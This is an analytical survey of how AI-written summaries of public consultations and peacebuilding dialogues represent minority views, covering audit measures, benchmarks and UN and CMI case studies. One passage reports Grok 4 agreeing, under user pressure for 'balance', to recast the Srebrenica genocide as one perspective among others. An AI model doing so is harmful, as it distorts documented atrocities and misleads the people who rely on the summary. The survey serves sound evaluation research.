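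These percentages are almost useless for judging the quality of the summaries. In any bell-shaped distribution, about 16% of the values are more than one standard deviation below the average. Suppose five residents have coverage scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.17, so the threshold is 0.33 and the first resident is excluded. If a better summary raises everyone's score by 0.2, the threshold also rises by 0.2, and the same resident is still excluded.

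Mahajan also tried a threshold two standard deviations below the average. In a bell curve, 2.3% of values would fall below it. The share of people below it was 1.6% on education but 4.6% on trust, so the trust summary does seem to have covered an unusually large number of people very poorly.

### Whose submissions scored lowest

The threshold is more useful for comparing groups. Mahajan used clustering software to divide the education texts into nine clusters and the trust texts into seven. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then named each cluster after reading its ten most typical texts. Some of the results were:

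| Topic | Cluster | People | Below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Critique of educational technology | 173 | 78.6% |
| Education | Opposition to AI in society | 387 | 40.3% |
| Education | Holistic education and community | 304 | 34.5% |
| Education | Scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 8% at most |
| Education | Workforce skills | 335 | 0% |
| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1% |

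(The 8% is an upper limit. The three worst-covered education clusters account for 397 of the 421 excluded people, which leaves at most 24 for the sceptics.)

These differences are much too large to be due to chance. Mahajan concludes that exclusion is concentrated among people who dissent from or criticise AI, but two clusters don't fit this pattern well. Nearly all of the 304 education sceptics were above the threshold, while a third of the people in the cluster on holistic education were below it, although its name doesn't suggest dissent. Subject matter may explain part of the gap, since a summary about teaching AI skills will be closer to any submission that discusses them, whether for or against.

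Readers can see what the official summary omits from the worst-covered education cluster without using embeddings. The cluster's members worried about companies exploiting data and taking over classroom technology, and about the loss of traditional teaching. The summary lists "job displacement, environmental harm and cognitive dependency" as concerns, but none of theirs.

The trust summary is harder to judge because it mentions "strong skepticism toward generative AI". However, it presents the sceptics as people who want strict regulation, which poorly describes anyone who also distrusts regulators.

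Coverage scores are less reliable for individuals than for clusters. In Mahajan's example, a summary turns "AI will destroy the teaching profession" into "concerns about job displacement". The two phrases are only moderately similar, but the summary still includes the person's view, though in a softened form. Mahajan therefore treats a low score as a reason to investigate, not as proof of exclusion.

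Writing style also affects the scores. After adjusting for other features of the texts, Mahajan found that the shortest fifth of submissions scored about 0.04 lower, roughly a third of a standard deviation. Submissions with more assertive language, such as "must" and "essential", scored about 0.02 higher. Mahajan interprets the lower scores for short submissions as a disadvantage for people who write briefly, but they may reflect a flaw in the measure. "No AI in schools" could score lower than a long paragraph making the same demand even if the summary covers both equally well.

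The choice of embedding model also affects who counts as excluded. When Mahajan repeated the analysis with two other models, they agreed with the first about whether a person was excluded in 86% to 91% of cases. Most people are above the threshold under any model, so agreement about who is excluded is lower. If each model excludes about 16% of people, only 57% to 72% of those excluded by one are also excluded by the other. Mahajan's software can generate pages where participants check whether the summary represented them, and many of the people told that it didn't would be told that it did if a different model were used.

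Of the 2,392 people who answered on both topics, 154 scored below both thresholds, when about 54 would be expected by chance. Mahajan suggests that the way these people write is partly responsible. Another likely reason is that someone who rejects AI in schools also rejects it elsewhere.

### Comparing the summary with the submissions as a whole

Coverage scores don't show whether a summary gives each view a fair amount of space. A summary with one sentence about ramps and five about buses could cover everyone, even if most people wrote about ramps. Mahajan's second measure, the Wasserstein distance, accounts for how much space each view gets. It is usually pictured as the least effort needed to reshape one pile of earth into another. The first pile is the submissions, and the second is the summary, with an equal amount of earth at each sentence.

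Suppose 90 residents want later buses, 30 want ramps, and the summary has four sentences. Each sentence must be assigned 30 residents, as it would be under balanced justified representation (BJR). The distance between a resident and a sentence is 0 if the sentence includes their request and 1 if it doesn't. If three sentences are about buses and one is about ramps, every resident can be assigned to a sentence that includes their request, so the Wasserstein distance is 0. If two are about buses and two are about ramps, 30 of the residents who want later buses have to be assigned to sentences about ramps. The version of the Wasserstein distance that Mahajan used is the square root of the average squared distance, which in this case is √(30/120) = 0.5.

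The official summaries had distances of 0.706 on education and 0.684 on trust. Six randomly chosen submissions did slightly better, averaging 0.671 and 0.665, but on trust the difference was smaller than the typical variation between random draws. Submissions an algorithm picked to minimise the distance did much better, at 0.594 and 0.580. However, a whole submission can be much longer than a summary sentence, so neither comparison is like for like.

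### Concept recall and precision

Mahajan also used software to extract key phrases from the submissions and the summaries. Concept recall is the share of the submissions' key phrases that appear in the summary. Concept precision is the share of the summary's key phrases that appear in the submissions. If the submissions contain ten key phrases and the summary contains three, two of which are also in the submissions, recall is 2/10 = 20% and precision is 2/3 = 67%.

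| Topic | Participants' phrases | Summary phrases | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 2,272 | 30 | 13.2% | 76.7% |
| Trust | 2,265 | 30 | 18.2% | 83.3% |

Mahajan mistakenly argues that fair compression would make recall and precision roughly equal, and calls the gap "inconsistent with good-faith compression". Recall has to be low when thousands of texts become six sentences. For example, a summary made up of 30 phrases copied from participants would have a precision of 100%, but if each phrase could match only one of the participants' 2,272, its recall would be 1.3%. Mahajan's figures are higher because one summary phrase could match several of the participants' phrases.

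The measure also gives a phrase that one person used as much weight as a phrase that hundreds used. Reporting recall separately for each cluster, weighted by the number of people who used each phrase, would be more informative. Precision is also flawed, because a summary can reuse participants' words and still change their meaning. For example, "Forty wheelchair users support the closure" would probably score well even if they opposed it.

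GPT-4o-mini compared 20 matching concepts on each topic with the original texts to look for changes in meaning. It judged that the summaries preserved 15 of the 20 on each topic, softened five on education and four on trust, and made one trust concept more abstract. According to Mahajan, the softening mostly affected language about urgency, opposition and risk. This is worrying if it is typical, but only nine concepts were softened, and a single model judged them all.

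The same model compared the stance of each education sentence with that of the ten closest submissions. It classified one sentence as matching their stance, four as softening it and one as reversing it. The sentence classified as a reversal was "Critical thinking, ethical reasoning and interdisciplinary skills were emphasized over narrow technical training." The participants who wrote the closest submissions wanted critical thinking and the humanities to replace AI-focused training, not just supplement it. The sentence expresses a weaker version of the same view, so "softening" seems a fairer label.

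Mahajan ran the model five times and took the majority answer. Its answers on the stance of the trust summary varied too much from run to run, so Mahajan left them out of the main analysis. The education answers were more consistent, though the model could have made the same mistake in all five runs.

### The corrected comparison with random text

The April version claimed that the official summaries covered participants worse than random submissions did. Mahajan drew six submissions at random, treated them as a summary and calculated everyone's coverage score, then repeated this 2,000 times. The average score was 0.565 on education, compared with 0.514 for the official summary, and 0.579 on trust, compared with 0.533. The official summaries therefore scored 9.1% and 8.0% lower.

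That comparison gave the random text an advantage. Each submission could contain answers to three questions, while each summary sentence was only a line or two. A longer text can contain more points, so it is more likely to resemble what other people wrote. *The Summary Loop* (2021) found a similar effect with a different coverage measure, which tests how many of an article's missing words a model can fill in after reading a summary. With summaries averaging 45 words, the model filled in 73% of the blanks correctly, compared with 48% for nine-word headlines.

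Mahajan later revised the paper and compared the official summaries with random text of exactly the same length. This time, according to the revised abstract, the official summaries had higher average coverage than the random text, although whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the embedding model. The claim that Canada's summaries were worse than random therefore no longer stands, and the 9.1% and 8.0% figures are not sound evidence against them.

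Beating random text is a weak test, though, and two other findings held after the revision. Low coverage was concentrated in certain groups, especially critics of educational technology and people who distrusted technology and its oversight. Extractive summaries of the same length did better than the official ones, both on average and for the worst-covered people.

Mahajan tested the extractive summaries on submissions that weren't used to choose their sentences, so the summaries weren't just tailored to particular people. They still had an advantage, because Mahajan chose the sentences for their coverage and then scored them on it, while ISED was trying to write a readable report. But the result shows that ISED had enough space to cover more of what people wrote.

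### What coverage scores and JR audits each miss

Coverage scores can detect groups that are too small for a JR audit to detect. On education, a summary of six sentences for 2,496 people gives a quota of 416, far above the 173 critics of educational technology. On the trust topic, the quota is about 460, also far above the 193 people who distrusted technology and oversight.

Coverage scores can also show that a summary left out a group's view even if the group's members worded it differently. The 22 high-street residents used two wordings, but all 22 get low scores if the embeddings can tell their view apart from the majority's.

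But a relative threshold can miss a large group. Suppose a slate of five statements gives 60 of 100 residents a coverage score of 0.3 and the other 40 a score of 0.6. The average is 0.42 and the standard deviation is about 0.15, so a threshold one standard deviation below the average is 0.27, and nobody counts as excluded. If one missing statement would suit all 60 better, they form a blocking coalition under a JR audit, at three times the quota of 20.

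A JR audit also identifies the statement that would fix the problem, whereas a low coverage score doesn't show whether such a statement exists. The people with the lowest scores may have nothing in common, in which case a new sentence might help only one of them. An auditor can combine the methods by using coverage scores to find a neglected cluster, reading some of its submissions, writing a sentence for it, and adding that sentence to the alternatives tested in a JR audit.

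If the cluster is still too small for a whole sentence, a word budget may give it some space. The official education summary has 104 words for 2,496 people, or one for every 24. If the 173 critics of educational technology all agreed on the wording, they could claim seven words, such as "Keep tech companies out of our classrooms".

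## How language models treat minority opinions in benchmark tests

An audit of one consultation can't show how language models treat minority opinions in general, so researchers give many models the same opinions and score all the summaries in the same way. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* describes DeliberationBank, a benchmark for this purpose.

### DeliberationBank and its judge

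DeliberationBank starts with 3,000 written opinions from people in the US, 300 on each of ten questions. Five questions have two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and five are open, such as how to change the tipping system. Five language models wrote 750 summaries of different subsets of these opinions.

The researchers then recruited another 4,500 people, six for each summary. Each person wrote their opinion on the question, then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on four points: how well it represented their view, how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary on the same points.

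Testing more models this way would be expensive, because a summary of 300 opinions needs 300 judgments, one for each participant. A language model could predict the ratings instead, but general-purpose models did this badly. They were given the same opinions, summaries and instructions as the human raters, yet the correlation between their judgments and people's never exceeded 0.4 on any of the four criteria. (A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0 would be no relationship.) Earlier studies found that model judges are inconsistent and that a text's length or authoritative tone can affect their judgments. The models also had no information about how this group of people uses a five-point scale. Even with five examples, GPT-5 reached a correlation of only 0.37 on representativeness.

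The researchers therefore trained their own judge from DeBERTa, a small language model, using 80% of the human judgments. Given the question, one person's opinion and a summary, it predicts that person's four ratings. On the other 20%, its predictions correlated with people's judgments at about 0.48 overall, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model.

A correlation of 0.48 is moderate, and it is hard to say how much better a judge could do. Only one person rated each pairing of an opinion with a summary, so the data doesn't show how closely two people with the same opinion would have agreed.

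The judge can misjudge some individuals and still rank models correctly, because errors partly cancel out in an average. But when it ranked five models on representativeness, its ranking had a correlation of only 0.60 with the human one. Swapping first and third place alone would produce that figure, and a random ranking would do at least as well 17.5% of the time. On the other three points, the judge's correlations with the human rankings were 0.90 to 1.

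It also did much worse on unfamiliar topics. On two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible work, its correlation with people's judgments of representativeness fell from 0.47 to 0.20. A town that wanted to use it for a consultation about buses would first need to collect human ratings on that topic.

### The gaps between minorities and everyone else

The researchers used the judge to score 18 models, nearly all from the generation of GPT-5, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4. These models are more than a year old, so the results may not hold for current ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores across the four points ranged from 0.550 for the smallest model to 0.622 for GPT-5-mini.

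Those averages say nothing about minorities, so the researchers ran a separate test with the 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on AI in daily life that they had collected to study self-described minorities and outliers. Each model summarised all 1,000 opinions on a question. The researchers then compared the average representativeness score of each minority with that of everyone else:

| Group | How much lower its score was |
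|---|---|
| People who thought their opinion differed from most people's | Up to 0.08 on tariffs, about 0.02 on AI |
| People whose replies were semantic outliers | About 0.03 and 0.04 on the two questions |
| Randomly chosen people | 0.001 to 0.002 |

Every model represented the self-described minority less well than other participants on both questions. The result for outliers also held on average across the ten original questions, with a gap of 0.036, compared with 0.001 for random groups.

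The people who felt outnumbered and the outliers overlap by less than a tenth, probably because people compared themselves with the whole country, while the outlier score compares a reply only with others on the same side. The low overlap doesn't mean that the two groups are opposites, because only a tenth of participants are outliers, and about a tenth of the people who felt outnumbered would be outliers even if being an outlier were unrelated to feeling outnumbered.

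### What the gaps might mean

The gaps are small. The judge's scale converts a rating r to (r + 1)/8, so one step on the five-point scale is worth 0.125. The largest gap, 0.08, is about two-thirds of a step, and a gap of 0.02 is about a sixth of a step.

However, a small average gap can hide serious omissions. A gap of 0.08 could mean that a summary represents everyone in the minority slightly less well, which might be a matter of wording. It could also mean that 16% of them would rate it 1 when they would otherwise have rated it 5, while the rest are as well represented as anyone else. In that case, the summary has probably left people's views out.

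A more basic problem is that the judge may have caused part of the gap. People with unusual opinions may be harder to please, and the judge could have learned to predict low ratings for them regardless of what the summary contains. It might then predict a low rating from the participant who wrote that tariffs restart conversations about race, even if the summary included that exact argument. The random groups don't rule this out, because they consist mostly of people with ordinary opinions. The agreement among 18 models doesn't rule it out either, since the same judge scored all of them on the same opinions.

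One way to check would be to write a summary that clearly includes the minority's arguments and have the judge score it. If the minority's score were still lower, the problem would be the judge. Another way would be to leave the judge out and see whether those of the 4,500 human raters who held unusual opinions felt less well represented.

Even a real gap wouldn't necessarily be unfair, since outliers whose views have nothing in common have no claim to a place on a proportional slate. The larger gap on tariffs, for participants who described themselves as a minority, is more worrying because many of them may share a view. The researchers suggest that this gap was larger because fewer participants identified as a minority on tariffs, but two questions are too few to test that explanation.

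The test prompt called for "an overall summary of the comments" and didn't mention minority views, so the results show what models do by default rather than the best they can do.

The February 2026 version of *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested whether models are biased by the order in which they receive opinions and found no meaningful effect. Stanford's web page for the paper still shows an older abstract that warns of this bias. The February abstract no longer includes the warning, but later papers still repeat it, including *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (September 2026).

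### Earlier tests on reviews and social media posts

Research on fair summarisation began with product reviews and social media posts, which are easy to collect in bulk. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023) tested nine language models of the time on six datasets and defined a fair summary as one that doesn't underrepresent any group's perspective. The models scored low on fairness, and so did the human-written summaries that came with the data, so an organiser can't assume that a person will write a fairer summary than a model. DeliberationBank has no human-written summaries, so it can't show whether people would leave smaller gaps than the models did.

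*Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024) tested 13 models on news, tweets and reviews. Most overrepresented certain ideologies, stances or sentiments. Larger models were fairer in some families, such as Llama 2 and Claude 3, but not consistently so among the GPT models and Llama 3.1.

### From retrieval to rewriting on Reddit

In most of these tests, the model receives every opinion it has to summarise. Many real systems instead search a large collection for relevant texts and have the model write an answer from the few they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The search can miss minority opinions, so the model never receives them.

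Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, followed comments through Reddit Answers, a search feature that writes answers from discussions on the website Reddit, where users vote comments up or down. The researchers took 10,000 questions from posts in 20 advice communities and submitted each one three times. They also downloaded the full discussions behind the answers, a total of 14.68 million comments.

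Only about a sixth of the posts the system retrieved to write its answers came from the community where the question originally appeared. If that community was small, about two-thirds of the retrieved posts came from larger ones. The results were also unstable. When the researchers repeated a question a few hours later, the system used exactly the same posts 42% of the time for large communities and 25% of the time for small ones. When the posts were the same, the text of the answer usually was too, so most of the variation came from the search, not the writing.

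Next, the system selects comments from the discussions it found. The median selected comment had a higher score than 91% of the comments in its discussion. Comments with a score of zero or less made up 5.1% of all comments but only 0.53% of the selected ones. A comment one standard deviation more formal than average had 49% higher odds of selection, while one with one standard deviation more personal experience than average had 21% lower odds. Votes and position in the discussion explained only 37% of the disadvantage for personal experience.

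The last stage rewrites the selected comments. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the words in the quoted comments but 0.06% of those in the answers. When GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 answered the same questions from web searches, the shares were 0.3% and 0.9%. In a consultation, such rewriting could turn "I can't get up the hill in my wheelchair" into "The hill may be difficult for some users," and readers would no longer know that someone had reported the problem.

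These findings don't directly measure bias against minorities. People downvote comments for being rude, wrong or off-topic as well as for being unpopular, and the audit can't show that a low score caused the system to pass over a comment. Reddit Answers is also supposed to give useful advice, so it can reasonably favour comments that other users found helpful. But if a council used a similar tool to find out what residents think of a bus route, favouring popular comments would hide the views of people who disagree with most of their neighbours.

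### Asking the model to be fair

The cheapest remedy is to change the prompt. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *REFER*, compared several prompts on 900 sets of 30 political tweets. In a third of the sets, the two sides had equal numbers, and in the rest one side had about three-quarters of the tweets. One prompt simply added "be fair with your output". Another told the model to think step by step, count how many tweets were on each side, and then write a summary that reflected those numbers. The scores below measure how far the mix of opinions in the summary departed from the mix in the tweets, so lower is fairer:

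| Model | Plain prompt | "Be fair" | Count first, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.6 | 32.1 | 30.1 |
| GPT-4o | 34.3 | 35.0 | 34.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.6 | 36.8 | 37.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.4 | 38.1 | 33.0 |

(The caption on the original results has the signs reversed and describes reductions in these scores as regressions.)

Asking the models to be fair had almost no effect, and made two of them slightly worse. Telling them to count first helped Llama 3.1 70B most, made hardly any difference to GPT-4o, and made the smallest model worse. In an example with product reviews, the smallest model did not follow the instruction to count. A second measure classifies each summary as fair or unfair. By that measure, between 64% and 67% of the tweet summaries were unfair, whichever prompt the researchers used.

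The fairest summaries came from a prompt that included the true counts. An organiser who already has votes, or whose staff have sorted the replies by stance, should therefore give the model the counts instead of asking it to work them out. That should help with proportions, but a count of 40 people who object to closing a bus stop doesn't show which of their reasons to include.

*Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) also found that prompting brought only marginal gains. It worked better to generate several drafts and keep the one with the best score for coverage and accuracy, much as the audit of deliberative polls picked the best of 100 slates. Training a model to prefer its higher-scoring drafts improved the summaries further, especially their accuracy.

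### Changing what the model receives

Another approach is to work out the balance of opinion before the model writes the summary. Aghaebe and colleagues found in a study of film reviews that GPT-5 and a mid-sized Qwen model could preserve disagreement when they combined the reviews themselves, but some other models did much worse. The researchers therefore had software record each critic's verdict on aspects such as the plot and the pacing. The software then calculated the overall set of verdicts that conflicted least with the critics' own, and the model only had to put the result into words. Performance then varied much less between models.

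The calculation can also drop a minority opinion, depending on how it adds up the conflicts. Suppose 60 critics like the plot and 40 dislike it. A rule that minimises the total number of contradictions will call the plot good, because that contradicts 40 critics rather than 60, and the model will never receive the 40 negative verdicts. For a public consultation, passing on both positions with their counts would be safer.

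In *WARP*, Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) changed which texts reach the model in systems that search for texts before summarising them. They labelled reviews on a seven-step scale from −30 (very negative) to +30 (very positive) and selected a set whose mix of labels was close to the mix in all the reviews, as measured by a version of the Wasserstein distance. Suppose 60% of a hotel's reviews are at +20 and 40% at −20. If a search returns five reviews at +20, two of the five (40%) would have to move 40 points to match the full set's mix, so the distance is 0.4 × 40 = 16. If it returns three at +20 and two at −20, the distance is 0.

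With 20 reviews per question, the method reduced the average distance from 13.6 to 2.8 for hotels and from 13.3 to 4.1 for cars. On a forum for Amazon sellers, a variant reduced it from 10.3 to 5.9. But the ordinary search was a weak baseline, because only 40% of the hotel reviews it returned were about the right hotel. Removing the others alone reduced the distance for hotels to about 7.4, so more than half of the improvement there came from filtering out irrelevant reviews rather than from balancing opinions.

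The effect on the written answers was smaller. Five language models compared answers based on five balanced reviews with answers based on five reviews from the ordinary search. The balanced version won 51 of the 156 comparisons, lost eight and tied 97. A simpler method that spreads the selection across positive and negative reviews did about as well, with 54 wins and seven losses. The balanced version led by eight percentage points when the models judged specifically whether an answer showed how common each view was.

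For a consultation, the main weakness of this method is that it balances only how positive or negative people are. A guest who complains about noise and one who couldn't get a wheelchair through the door might both score −20. A selection could match the overall mix of scores perfectly and still leave out the problem with the door.

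## AI summaries in peacebuilding dialogues

In June 2020, the United Nations (UN) used AI to consult the public during a peace process for the first time, in Yemen. Since then, UN missions and peacebuilding organisations have asked thousands of people in conflict zones for their views and summarised the answers for negotiators. A faulty summary can do more harm in these settings than in a consultation about local bus services, and a fair one is harder to define.

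### How conflict changes the problem

The sides in a conflict often need equal standing, however many people each brings to a dialogue. Suppose 120 people take part, 80 from side A and 20 each from sides B and C, and the summary has room for five statements. A group then needs 24 people, a fifth of the total, to claim a statement, so side B can't claim one even if all 20 of its people want the same thing. An organiser could fix this by giving each person from side A a weight of 0.5 and everyone else a weight of 2. Each side would then count as 40 people, and side B could claim a statement.

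But these weights can hurt a minority within the largest side. If 30 people from side A disagree with the rest of their side, they exceed the quota when everyone counts equally, but with the weights they count as only 15. An organiser who cares about both kinds of minority should test the summary with and without the weights.

Some people can't safely take part in peace dialogues. *Leveraging AI in peace processes* (Wählisch and Kufus, 2025) cites research showing that units linked to Myanmar's military infiltrated activists' forums, tracked digital peace dialogues and used participants' data for retaliation. The UN mission in Libya (UNSMIL) surveyed nearly 6,000 people online in early 2026. Its *Structured Dialogue drew on ideas from thousands of Libyans* reports that 67% named fear of arrest or retaliation as the main reason people can't express political views online. The most frightened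 people probably didn't answer the survey.

Language models also handle languages and dialects unevenly. The UN helped build a collection of texts in Yemeni, Sudanese, Iraqi and Libyan Arabic because large technology companies had often neglected such dialects. Wählisch and Kufus also cite a study in which GPT-3.5 gave death tolls for Israeli airstrikes that were 34% lower on average when asked in Hebrew than in Arabic.

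Asking a model for balance can distort a summary too. Kryshtal (2026), in *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?*, tested nine model configurations in 90 simulated conversations each. When users pushed for a balanced treatment of documented atrocities, five of the nine failed at least 80% of the time. In one conversation, Grok 4 agreed to rewrite a summary of the Srebrenica genocide to present "genocide", a finding confirmed by international courts, as one perspective among others. It also failed 60% of the conversations with ethnic slurs or coded language, while the best models failed none. These tests didn't involve summarising a dialogue, and another model did the scoring. Still, a mediator who asks for a "neutral" summary could get a softened account of what happened to a persecuted minority.

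### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders in 2024

Konya and colleagues describe a process that ran from April to July 2024 with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of peacebuilding groups. The participants were peacebuilders who chose to take part, so they don't represent the Israeli or Palestinian public. About 100 joined the first phase and about 120 the second.

The organisers worried that a two-sided process would marginalise Palestinian citizens of Israel. They therefore treated them as a third side, alongside Israeli Jews and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. Each side first held its own dialogue about its values, its hopes for the future and its red lines, meaning conduct that would make further dialogue impossible. Israeli Jews went first because the first group had to take part without any encouraging results from the others, and the organisers thought the more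 powerful side should do so. A joint dialogue followed. Each of the four dialogues had five steps:

1. Participants joined a video call and then a live session on Remesh, which usually stayed open for a few more days. They took part anonymously, and Remesh predicted the missing votes as usual.
2. The team used two bridging scores to select answers that were likely to appeal across divides.
3. GPT-4 listed the unique ideas in those answers and drafted a statement for each, keeping participants' wording where possible.
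4. Native speakers compared the drafts with the original answers, and representatives of all sides reviewed and revised them.
5. Participants rated their agreement with every statement on a five-point scale and ranked the statements. This vote involved no predictions.

People from all sides also discussed the results between dialogues. One red line for Israeli Jews was any justification of the 7 October 2023 attack. Some people in the discussion worried that this would also rule out explaining why the attack happened. The group agreed that the red line covered claims that the attack was morally right, but not explanations of its causes. Without that discussion, a model's summary could have excluded a legitimate view from the joint dialogue.

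Native speakers compared drafts without knowing which prompts had produced them, and always preferred the ones produced by prompts in their own language. In the joint dialogue, however, Google Translate translated the answers live, and nobody checked the translations before participants voted on them.

The prompts may also have influenced the results. They asked the model to list each idea only once, so the list didn't show how many people shared it. The Hebrew and Arabic prompts also gave lasting peace and security in the region as an example of an outcome, and one of the visions from the Palestinian dialogue was "Regional peace and prosperity". Peacebuilders could easily have come up with this themselves, but an example less related to the subject would have been safer.

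### What the sides agreed on

The joint dialogue produced five demands to world leaders and five messages to people in the region. The last column shows agreement on whichever side agreed least:

| Audience | Statement, shortened | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| World leaders | Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% |
| World leaders | Recognise both sides' trauma | 90% |
| World leaders | International fund for a long-term solution | 93% |
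| World leaders | Include civil society in peace talks | 94% |
| World leaders | Global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | 93% |
| Residents | Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% |
| Residents | Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | 84% |
| Residents | Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate | 92% |
| Residents | Recognise both peoples' right to self-determination | 96% |
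| Residents | Regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% |

The often-quoted figure of at least 84% agreement on each side comes from the statement about the occupation. This is one of the most specific and contentious statements, so the method can produce more than platitudes. Konya and colleagues don't publish separate results for each side. If the least supportive side had 40 participants, about six didn't agree.

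The rankings suggest that a committed minority may have backed one of the five demands, recognition of both sides' trauma. The organisers combined the rankings in two ways, giving each side equal influence in both. The trauma demand came last under a points system, which awards 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. It came second under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the demand with the fewest first choices. This difference could arise if a small group ranked it very high and most people ranked it low. The joint letter to world leaders lists the demands in the order the points system produced, with trauma last.

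Views could drop out at several stages. In the joint dialogue, an answer that appealed to only one side was unlikely to pass the bridging step. The second bridging score prevented a wrong prediction about one subgroup, such as an age group, from excluding a statement, but it also prevented a subgroup with a real objection from blocking one.

The final results compare only the three sides. If 16% of Palestinian participants from the West Bank and Gaza rejected a statement, for example, readers could not tell whether they were scattered individuals or most of the participants from Gaza.

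Some views also lost detail when they were merged. Palestinian citizens of Israel produced the statement "Justice, equality and liberation for all", which the organisers listed as an example of the shared value "equality". The organisers warn that such labels express only a common thread, but a reader who sees just the label won't learn about the call for liberation.

### The United Nations' dialogues

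The UN has run more than 60 dialogues on the Remesh platform, according to Konya and colleagues. *Practical Guidance for Digital Inclusion* (2026), published by the Finnish peacemaking foundation CMI, reports dialogues in more than 20 settings, including Afghanistan, Guatemala, Libya and Yemen. Up to 1,000 people at a time can take part in their own languages and dialects.

The first dialogue, in Yemen, had over 500 participants and three hours of live discussion. *Cutting-Edge Tech in the Service of Inclusive Peace in Yemen*, published by the office of the UN envoy (OSESGY), includes interviews with two participants. Both valued the anonymity. But Muna Luqman, founder of Food4Humanity, couldn't answer most of the open questions before the next one appeared, and Ahmed Baider, a journalist, had to keep refreshing the page because the internet was slow. The results therefore probably favoured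 people who typed quickly and had good connections.

In Libya, the UN published very short summaries that mostly describe majority opinion. UNSMIL's *ASRSG Williams conducts digital dialogue with 1000 Libyans* (2021) reports that 76% of participants favoured elections on 24 December 2021, but leaves out what the other 24% wanted. It also reports that all participants supported the ceasefire, which would be very unusual among 1,000 people. An earlier UNSMIL summary of a dialogue with about 1,000 people aged 18 to 30 uses phrases such as "vast majority" and "most of them". Neither summary names the people who wrote or checked it.

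Women made up no more than 15% of participants in any of five Libyan dialogues, according to *AI for Peacebuilding*, by the UN's political affairs department (DPPA). If 1,000 people took part and the summary had five statements, the quota for claiming a statement would be 200 people. Even if all 150 women wanted the same thing, they would have no claim to a statement without support from men. The project team analysed the answers from women and ethnic minorities separately, but the two published summaries mention neither group.

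These omissions matter because the findings reached negotiators. Wählisch and Kufus report that Stephanie Williams, who led some of the talks for the UN, took the findings to the negotiating parties and the UN Security Council.

### CMI's consultation in Yemen

CMI has used Remesh in Sudan with women's groups and young people. CMI's *“Digital peacemaking” terminology* (2026) also describes slower consultations it has run by phone message in Yemen, Sudan, Guinea-Bissau and the South Caucasus. In the South Caucasus, software grouped the answers from Armenians and Azerbaijanis by theme and highlighted the ideas with the strongest support. Highlighting ideas this way can leave out minorities for the same reason that listing the most popular Polis comments can.

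*AI-Facilitated Youth Consultation in Yemen* (Kufus, 2026) gives the most detail about CMI's methods. Between January and March 2025, 150 young people told a WhatsApp chatbot what they thought of a vision for Yemen's future that political parties had drafted. They answered ten open questions in Yemeni Arabic, and about 60% of the answers were voice messages. Software transcribed these and translated them into English. Talk to the City, an open-source tool, then extracted 1,742 arguments, sorted them into seven themes and linked them to quotes.

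(The published figures vary. Kufus counts 17 governorates and seven parties or other political groups, whereas CMI's *Amplifying youth voices in conflict zones* (2025) counts 18 and eight, and only seven questions. It adds that 37% of participants were women.)

The tool extracted more than one argument per answer, so extraction may not have lost much. The risk is greater when someone reduces 1,742 arguments to a few pages for party leaders.

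CMI staff compared the themes with the original answers and found most of the sorting accurate. The tool sometimes confused closely related ideas, such as federalism and decentralisation. That is a serious error in Yemen, where disputes over federalism helped bring down an earlier national dialogue. Some translations also oversimplified political concepts, and staff corrected those translations by hand. Kufus doesn't report how many errors they found.

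Of the participants, 77% viewed the vision favourably and 8.7%, or 13 people, viewed it mainly negatively. The critics mostly disagreed about whether the south should become independent, which is one of the main disputes in the conflict. On a slate of ten statements, the quota would be 15 people, so the critics would be too few to claim a statement. Party officials nominated the participants, and different recruitment might have produced more critics.

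The tool also found three questions on which participants split almost evenly: whether national reconciliation is still possible, whether foreign involvement helps, and whether democracy or stability should come first. Reporting these splits helps avoid a false consensus, but a search for even splits won't find a view that only 13 people hold.

### What organisers have evaluated

The published evidence is mostly about participation and agreement:

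| Process | Reported | Not reported |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders | Lowest agreement on any side | Results for each side or subgroup |
| UN in Yemen, 2020 | Number of participants, two interviews | Whether participants felt the summary represented them |
| UN in Libya, 2020–21 | Number of participants, share of women, some majority views | Most minority views, who checked the summaries |
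| CMI in Yemen, 2025 | 94% completion rate, manual checks | Error rate, participants' ratings of the final report |

None of these projects compared its summary with one produced by another method. When CMI sent its report back to participants, it could have asked them whether the report represented them.

There is little outside research. For *Critical Evaluation of AI-Powered Digital Dialogue Tools in Peacemaking*, Altiok interviewed participants in the UN's dialogues in Libya and Yemen. The preliminary findings from 2023 were that the dialogues worsened digital divides, raised new privacy concerns and violated the principle of doing no harm. The findings don't show whose views the summaries left out.

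Nobody appears to have published a proportionality audit of a peacebuilding summary, but the votes on the Israeli-Palestinian letter to world leaders allow a rough one. At least 94% of each side supported including civil society in peace talks, so at most 6% of participants approved of nothing in the letter. The quota for five demands is 20% of participants, which puts the JR value at 0.3 or less. The letter therefore easily satisfies justified representation.

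The letter is even in the core. For a group to have a valid objection, 20% of participants would have to approve none of the demands, or 40% at most one, or 60% at most two, and so on. None of these is the case, because the published figures imply that at least 62% of participants approved all five.

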